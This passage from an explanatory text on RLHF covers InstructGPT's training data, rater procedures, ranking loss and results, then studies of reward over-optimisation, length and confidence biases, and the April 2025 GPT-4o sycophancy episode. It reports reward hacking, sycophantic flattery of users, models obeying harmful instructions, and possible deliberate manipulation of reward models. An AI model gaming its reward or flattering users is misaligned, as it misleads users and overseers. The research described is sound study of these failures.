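| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The first total overstates the variety of the demonstrations. When a rater wrote an instruction with several examples, the researchers turned it into several training items. In each item, the model had to produce the answer to one example, with the others shown in the prompt. Many demonstrations were also short. Half of the answers to raters' own prompts were at most 18 tokens long, and half of those to customers' prompts were at most 39. The reinforcement learning prompts needed no human answers, because the reward model scored whatever the policy wrote.

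Raters sorted the prompts for the reward model into ten categories. Generation, such as writing a story or an advertisement, made up 45.6%. Questions without a source text made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6% and summarisation 4.2%. Translation had no category of its own, and the paper lists a request to translate a sentence into Spanish under rewriting. About 96% of the data was in English.

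Translation and summarisation, the tasks on which researchers had developed the method, were therefore a small part of the new training. If the 4.2% share held for the training prompts, about 1,400 of them asked for summaries. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, these would have yielded between 8,000 and 50,000 comparisons of summaries, fewer than the 64,832 in the Reddit project.

### Raters who had to infer the request

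Raters in the Reddit project answered the same question about every post. An InstructGPT rater might judge rap lyrics about a news story, then a list of course titles the model had extracted from a table. Some prompts also dealt with sensitive subjects.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, after a screening test. The researchers checked whether candidates flagged the same texts as sensitive as they did and ranked outputs in a similar order, aiming for about 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers looked for an average score of about 6 out of 7. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offensive material about many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

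Raters then had to work out what each customer wanted. The opening "There once was a wise frog named Julius" contains no instruction, but a rater could reasonably infer that the customer wanted the rest of the story. The researchers told raters to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and raters marked 7.9% of the reward model prompts as ambiguous. Customers never saw the ranked outputs, so they could not correct a wrong guess. Usually no second rater could either, because most comparisons had only one rater.

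Even so, the raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, about the same as the 72% in the Reddit project's training data. Agreement depends on which outputs people compare, and an answer that ignores the question is easy to reject, so the similar rates don't show that general requests are as easy to judge as summaries.

### Why all the pairs from one prompt train together

Raters first scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violence. They then ranked all the outputs for the prompt, with ties allowed. The reward model learned only from the rankings.

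Ranking several outputs at once collects comparisons faster than showing two at a time, because a ranking of four outputs contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

The pairs from a ranking contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Nine outputs give 36 pairs, but singling out one of their 362,880 possible orders takes only about 18.5 yes-or-no answers.

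The overlap also made the reward model overfit when the researchers first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if each were a separate judgment. The model fitted the training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. In a ranking of nine, every output belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the data could update the model's weights on the same text eight times.

Processing all the pairs from a prompt in the same update solved the problem. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

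loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose a rater ranks four outputs A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 0, 1 and −1. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly but puts C above B. That pair contributes 1.31 to the summed loss of 2.24, more than the other five together, so the update mainly raises the score of B and lowers that of C.

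The model computes each output's score once and uses it in every pair that includes that output, so nine outputs need only nine passes through the network. According to Ouyang and colleagues, this saved a lot of computation and greatly improved accuracy on new comparisons. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine outputs from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

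### Results against GPT-3

In the main test, raters compared how the models answered prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

Part of that margin came from GPT-3's failure to recognise instructions, which a better prompt can partly fix. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prefix to add to customers' prompts to get GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used the prefix that the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with this prefix.

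Raters also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even with the prefix. The larger model has about 135 times as many parameters, so this became the paper's best-known result. It does not mean that the small model knew more. A large model that responds to a question with more questions will lose to a small one that tries to answer. OpenAI described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day.)

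On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT was also better at obeying explicit limits, such as a request for an answer in two paragraphs.

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

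### Results against models trained on public tasks

Other researchers had taught models to follow instructions without collecting new human judgments. They took public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, and added a written instruction to each task. FLAN and T0 are two large collections of this kind.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0, and used their reward model to choose the best version of each model. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

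The comparison is better evidence about data than about reinforcement learning. The FLAN model won 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% against OpenAI's model trained only on demonstrations. Training on about 13,000 demonstrations by raters therefore produced a more useful model for these customers than training on a million public examples.

The researchers attributed this to the choice of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also thought that public datasets could not easily match the variety of real requests. The ranking might have been different on a test made up of public tasks.

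### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning?

InstructGPT allows a fairer comparison between reinforcement learning and training on demonstrations alone than the Reddit project did, since screened, paid raters produced both the demonstrations and the rankings. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations 73.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added a lot to training on demonstrations.

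The two models also differed in their supervised training, however. The supervised model was trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, while the model that went on to reinforcement learning was trained on them for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. After the first pass, the supervised model became worse at predicting demonstrations it had not been trained on, which is normally a reason to stop. Further passes still raised its reward-model score and its ratings from people, so likeness to human text was again a poor guide to quality.

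The researchers also used the reward model to choose the final supervised model, so even this baseline benefited from the rankings. The rankings required human work beyond the demonstrations, and they did not test whether spending the same hours on more demonstrations would have worked as well.

The 85% win rate over GPT-3 also cannot be divided cleanly between the two kinds of training, because the win rates do not combine as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. InstructGPT beat the supervised model in 73.4% of comparisons, and T0 beat the supervised model in only 26.8%. If all three could be ranked on a single scale of quality, InstructGPT should have beaten T0 88% of the time, but it won 79%, plus or minus four points.

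More specific measures show where each kind of training helped. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives these results, combined across model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
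| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The announcement gives a slightly lower rate of invented facts for InstructGPT than the paper's 21%. On either figure, the improvement over GPT-3 came entirely from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. Demonstrations also produced almost all of the reduction in toxicity and most of the gain in appropriateness. Reinforcement learning produced the gain on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

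The length of the answers may explain some of this, since the demonstrations were short and a short answer has less room for made-up claims. In the toxicity test, where models continued a given text, the researchers suspected that the supervised model was writing very short or broken continuations.

TruthfulQA shows a similar pattern at 175 billion parameters. In an ordinary question-and-answer format, 51.5% of the supervised model's answers were true, compared with 28.4% of GPT-3's. But only 27.1% were both true and informative, compared with 25.1% for GPT-3. For InstructGPT, 71.2% of answers were true and 68.9% were both true and informative. These figures come from automatic graders, which overstated the gains from reinforcement learning, according to the paper's acknowledgements. Even so, the supervised model seems to have avoided falsehoods partly by saying little, while reinforcement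 learning made answers more useful and gave them more chances to be wrong.

### What counts as a better answer

The instructions to raters may also help explain the extra inventions. For the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues could define quality as how faithfully a summary conveyed a post to someone who would read only the summary, and raters could check this against the post. No single definition of that kind covers poems, sales emails and medical questions.

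Ouyang and colleagues adapted a framework from *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. The paper proposed using general assistants to study alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. It defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, and tested how some simple methods performed as models grew. The InstructGPT team evaluated truthfulness instead of honesty because honesty depends on whether a statement matches what the speaker believes, and the team had no way to read a model's beliefs.

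These aims conflict when, for example, someone asks for help with a fraud. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Applying the second order in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. The researchers left this for later, because the right refusals depend on how a customer uses the model, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

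The evaluation therefore used different priorities from InstructGPT's training, which makes the model's wins somewhat more impressive. The training priorities may also have encouraged the model to make things up, because a rater who puts helpfulness first could prefer a full answer with one made-up detail to a brief, accurate one. The published results do not show how much this mattered compared with the length of the answers.

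The effect on harmful requests is clearer. When the researchers told the 175-billion-parameter models to complete sentences in the most biased and offensive way possible, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. InstructGPT followed this instruction better than GPT-3 did, as it followed instructions better in general. The researchers called this willingness to follow harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

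Even the evaluation rules left much to the raters' judgement. They could rank a much more helpful answer above one that was slightly more truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, they had to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The researchers first asked them whether each output was potentially harmful, but switched to narrower questions because this required too much guessing about how people would use the output. The new questions included whether it gave harmful advice or insulted a protected group.

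The preferences that shaped InstructGPT came from several groups. Customers chose the prompts, raters ranked the answers, and researchers wrote the raters' instructions and advised on difficult cases. The end users of customers' products had little say, and their interests may differ from the customers'. A company might want users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model with a particular group of people for a particular application, and did not argue that these were the right people to ask.

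### How pipelines in 2025 and 2026 changed each step

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents InstructGPT's three steps as the standard form of RLHF. It adds that companies usually repeat the steps, updating their preference data, reward models and test prompts as they go. The InstructGPT team also described the process as repeatable, but most of its comparisons came from supervised models rather than from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

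Developers now usually add another stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the order as supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This requires no raters or reward model, but it works only for tasks where a program can check the result reliably, which generally excludes writing stories or summaries.

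Models are still trained on demonstrations, but raters often no longer write them for the project. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters without collecting any new human judgments or demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning used nine million examples from 17 public datasets, about 700 times as many as InstructGPT had, and other models had written many of the answers. The team regarded this stage as building the model's abilities, whereas OpenAI had described its own much smaller stage as helping to unlock abilities the model already had.

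Human comparisons have changed more. *What Broke & Why* notes that the judge in preference tuning is more often a small network trained to predict people's preferences than a person. Some pipelines skip judging individual answers altogether. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model whose developers built 125,000 pairs for DPO by taking the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. They assumed that the larger model writes better. For other pairs, they had GPT-4.1 choose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

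This saves a lot of human work, but the policy can learn behaviour nobody intended. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged led to less sycophancy than training only on the pairs built by the rule. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model trained on AI judges' choices may inherit their biases.

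PPO also has common replacements. *WildTrace* (2026) describes modern training recipes as typically combining supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, often with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so it does not need PPO's value network. Google's translation system used a similar average as its baseline in 2016.

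Amazon's pipeline for Rufus-Air combines these parts in eight stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning and for coding. The next stage trains the model to follow instructions exactly, using a language model to judge its responses against a list of criteria. Three stages then teach it to use tools, and RLHF comes last. RLHF raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The version released by the base model's own developers still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

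Chang and colleagues ordered the training stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit each reward. They put RLHF last to limit how long the policy could train against the learned reward model for open-ended writing, which was the reward they trusted least.

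## Controlled tests of pushing a learned reward too far

Amazon's team put RLHF last to guard against over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while human ratings of quality fall. OpenAI measured this on summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, and in 2022 its researchers found a curve of the same shape on general instructions.

### Better scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own, and the researchers checked the results against the win rates the reward model predicted.

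When a large penalty kept optimisation light, the summaries improved. As the penalty shrank, the actual win rate fell further below the predicted one, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with raters' preferences.

Overlap scores fail in the same way, but sooner. In a second test, the researchers used either ROUGE or a reward model to select summaries in best-of-N sampling. As N grew, the summaries selected with ROUGE stopped improving earlier, and at a much lower win rate, than those selected with any of the reward models, including one trained on about three-quarters of the data. Learned translation metrics have since been shown to be exploitable in a similar way.

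### A reward model in place of the raters

Every point on these curves required many human comparisons, so finding out how the turning point depends on the reward model would have been expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" judge, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to the kind of prompts used for InstructGPT, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

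The researchers then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the answers with the gold model. The gold score defines true quality in this setting and takes little effort to measure. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

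best-of-N: gain = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

Here a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

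For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4.

| d | KL | N (approximate) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few sampled answers. Sampling 22,000 answers instead of 147 takes 150 times as much computation, and the chosen answer is no better than the best of six.

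Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than this. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250, which no feasible number of draws could match. The curve for reinforcement learning also bends more slowly. With the same constants, the second formula would peak at d = e³, or about 20, a KL divergence of about 400. Real constants differ between the methods, so KL is a poor way to compare them. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

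### Why the curve turns down

Part of the shortfall comes from noise. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because the error accounts for the other point. This kind of noise slows the gain from choosing higher-scoring answers but doesn't reverse it.

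The fall needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes answers longer than any that people compared, and at some point the extra length stops helping.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves bent less. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but training four times on the same ones gave none. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

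Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

These results extend the summarisation finding to general instructions, but a model judged the outputs. The gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. The experiment also could not detect cases where raters' choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, and reward-seeking in recent models has made this more plausible.

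### Length

The summary reward model had already learned to overvalue length. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. The larger reward model did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people chose them (84.1%). But when the edits made the summary shorter, the model favoured the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Raters in that project also tended to prefer longer summaries, but less strongly than the reward model did.

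The same thing happened with assistants. Gao and colleagues note that policies trained in the InstructGPT setting sometimes wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues among the evidence that learned rewards rise with length and that the resulting models are wordy. The effect can still be large. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of open-ended requests.

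Developers have tried to correct reward models' preference for length, sometimes too strongly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct solutions to school mathematics problems above incorrect ones. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words. The correct solutions were about 170 words long in the first test and were padded to about 480 words in the second. A reward model that ignored padding would do equally well in both. The oldest model did no better than chance with the short correct solutions but usually scored the padded ones above the incorrect ones. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with the padded solutions than with the short ones, sometimes scoring a short incorrect solution above a padded correct one.

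Fein and colleagues then identified the pattern of activity inside the reward models that distinguished padded solutions from short ones, and removed it. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five reward models, the chosen answers also won more often after adjusting for length.

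*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes a different correction, which rescales rewards during training. Qwen3-8B's answers grew longer at first, then shrank to an average of 1,178 tokens, while its score on the test rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

A simple penalty on length can do damage elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

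At λ = 8, the length penalty reduced the reward by 4 points for an extra 50 tokens. Average length fell to 170 tokens, as intended, from 204 when training without the penalty. But accuracy on factual questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell from 56% to 41%, and its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy and confidence had stayed at their original levels without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so the policy could use fewer tokens and gain reward by sounding sure.

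Testing the reward model alone would not reveal this, because the problem appears only in answers from a policy trained against that model. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out a shift from one bias to another. They recommended using the corrected reward model to train a policy or select answers, then measuring the answers' length, confidence and sycophancy together.

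### Hedging

InstructGPT had the opposite fault, hedging even when the answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed the size of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and other factors before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated, as it almost certainly would be.

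Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions to raters were partly responsible for the hedging. They had asked raters to reward humility about what a model can know, so raters may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. They based this guess on examples, and did not count how often InstructGPT hedged or test other instructions. If they were right, the instructions helped cause the hedging, much as a shortcut taken by raters had encouraged copied summaries in 2019.

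Current reward models mostly err in the other direction, favouring answers that sound certain. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it. When the correct answer included the phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained against such a reward model would be rewarded for sounding certain even when it is wrong.

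### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

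OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that changes to the model's memory of users and to its data may also have contributed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

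Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the trial users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

This differs from what Gao and colleagues measured, because OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards instead of optimising one fixed reward further. It also published no figures for the separate signals. The trial users liked the new model, so there is no sign that the ratings failed to predict what people would approve of at the time. But approval of a single answer is a poor measure of whether the advice is good for someone. A more accurate model of thumbs-up ratings, or one trained on new ratings, would have had the same problem.

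Flattery can come from the reward model as well as from the ratings. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models then favoured a wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a pattern of internal activity, which had worked for length, did not work here because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

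### Stronger penalties

The simplest remedy for over-optimisation is to keep the policy closer to its starting point, for example with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from that point. It only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping training early, though they warned that other training settings might give a different result. On this evidence, a penalty helps only if the developer knows roughly at what distance the gold score peaks.

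Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how that point should depend on the amount of data. The best of n random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is, for large n, about σ√(2 log n) above average. A policy that may move by a KL divergence of K can do about as well as the best of e^K draws. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. They proved that the average gain in true quality can never exceed

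σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is larger than the second term, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. The sensible limit on KL therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, where KL is roughly log N − 1, this means that twice as many comparisons justify about twice as many draws.

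To test the theory, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest quality reached varied with √(log M), which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though log M fitted almost as well in several cases. Improvement at that rate is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. The rule has not yet been tested with human preferences as the judge. It also hasn't been tested with full policy training, because the experiments only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model.

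### Reward model ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or the lowest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studied this as an alternative to larger reward models, which are not always practical. If three models give an answer 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0, the lowest score reflects a weakness that the other two do not. But if all three models overrate long answers, the lowest score for a long answer will still be too high.

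*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that combining reward models' scores cautiously can reduce over-optimisation substantially, especially when the comparisons contain errors. Ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminates the problem, because all the members share some faults. For example, all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised expressions of doubt.

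### Fresh comparisons

Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as both OpenAI summarisation projects did. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this should help. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and the constants stay the same, the gain becomes

d(a − b log d + b log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, one round gives a gain of 5.0 and four rounds give 12.0. Each further round adds less because log k grows more and more slowly.

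In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter judge. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, policies beyond a KL divergence of about 200 collapsed, with gold scores below zero. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the supervised model stayed above zero at the same KL divergence, even when the reward model had learned only from the latest comparisons. That reward model had no more data than the first one, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset, though training on all the comparisons collected so far helped more.

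The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles improved with larger reward models. Policies that restarted from the supervised model each round did best, while those that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation.

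Retraining a reward model on new comparisons can even reinforce its errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, showed mathematically how this can happen when a policy exploits those errors and thereby changes the retraining data. In their small-scale experiments, the errors were most likely to be reinforced when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. They proposed an extra penalty on outputs that would push the next reward model towards overrating them, and found that it prevented the collapse in simulations and in a language model with 1 billion parameters.

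The two studies are probably compatible. In the most successful version of the method that Wolf and colleagues tested, the reward model kept the old comparisons and the policy started afresh each round, so errors had less chance to build up. Both studies used small policies, and Wolf and colleagues used a simulated judge, so it is still uncertain how much fresh comparisons from real raters would help over many rounds.

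## Translation and summarisation after general training: benchmarks and direct comparisons

Training GPT-3 on customers' requests, which produced InstructGPT, made it better at following instructions but worse at translating French. InstructGPT's summaries of Reddit posts were still judged worse than human-written ones more often than better. General models have since become very good at both tasks. People now often prefer their translations to those of specialised systems that score higher on automatic metrics.

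### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public datasets as well as on customers' prompts. After reinforcement learning on the prompts alone, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several of the public datasets, including French–English translation from the 2015 WMT competition. The others included SQuAD, which asks questions about short passages, DROP, whose questions often need counting or arithmetic, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

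The researchers called this an alignment tax, meaning the ability on other tasks that a model loses through preference training. They worried that a large loss would tempt developers to skip the training and use more capable but less aligned models.

Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning. The policy then maximises the sum of two averages:

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

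The first average is the usual penalised reward over the policy's answers to customers' prompts. The second is over passages z of pretraining text, and it falls if the policy becomes worse at predicting them. The coefficient γ weights the second average.

Increasing β, which strengthens the KL penalty keeping the policy close to its starting model, lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. A suitable γ restored both scores with only a small drop in reward. Measuring the KL penalty from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model gave similar results, so the choice of starting model does not explain the incomplete recovery.

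A more likely explanation is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty measures changes only in answers to customers' prompts, which were nearly all in English. If an update improves English answers but weakens the model's French, the damage barely increases the penalty, and a larger β mostly limits the improvement in English. Pretraining text includes some French, so the added term penalises the damage directly.

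Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reversed only some of InstructGPT's benchmark losses. The model ended above GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed below it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Raters liked the answers about equally with and without the pretraining updates, so a developer who looked only at customers' prompts would have missed both the losses and the partial recovery.

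The alignment tax also depends on the size of the model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at Anthropic, trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After RLHF, the small models did much worse on standard language tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better than before on tests without worked examples in the prompt and about as well as before on tests with them.

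This does not contradict the InstructGPT result, because Anthropic's tests did not include translation. They did include HellaSwag, the dataset on which InstructGPT also scored higher.

Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness mixed with comparisons of summaries. Mixing the data did not reduce accuracy on either kind, so one reward model can learn general and specialised preferences together. This does not show that general comparisons alone teach a model to summarise well, because the reward model also learned from judgments of summaries.

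### Summaries from general models

InstructGPT's training data included few requests for summaries, and early results suggested that its summaries could be better. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 35% of the time.

The researchers then collected 100 written comments on a model's summaries. For each comment, a language model produced many revised summaries, and the researchers kept the revision most similar to the comment. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these revisions, and its summaries won 51% of the time.

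People writing comments can point out that a summary leaves out the poster's question, while people comparing summaries only indicate which one is better. This may be why a small number of comments was enough to make a difference. The result also suggests that the general model had most of the ability it needed but had not learned what people wanted from this kind of summary.

General models soon did better than specialised ones at summarising news articles. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared models fine-tuned on news datasets with a later version of GPT-3 that was given only a short instruction. People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although their ROUGE scores were much lower. ROUGE measures overlap with reference summaries, so it favoured the fine-tuned models, which had learned to imitate the references' style.

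The reference summaries were part of the problem, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with CNN and Daily Mail highlights. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) therefore hired freelance writers to produce better ones for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. People judged the best model's summaries to be about as good as the freelancers', even though the freelancers paraphrased more. Across ten models, training to follow instructions affected summary quality more than model size did.

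Both studies relied on text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained without PPO. The model had learned to imitate demonstrations and the model-written answers that raters scored highest. The results therefore support general training with human feedback, but they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular.

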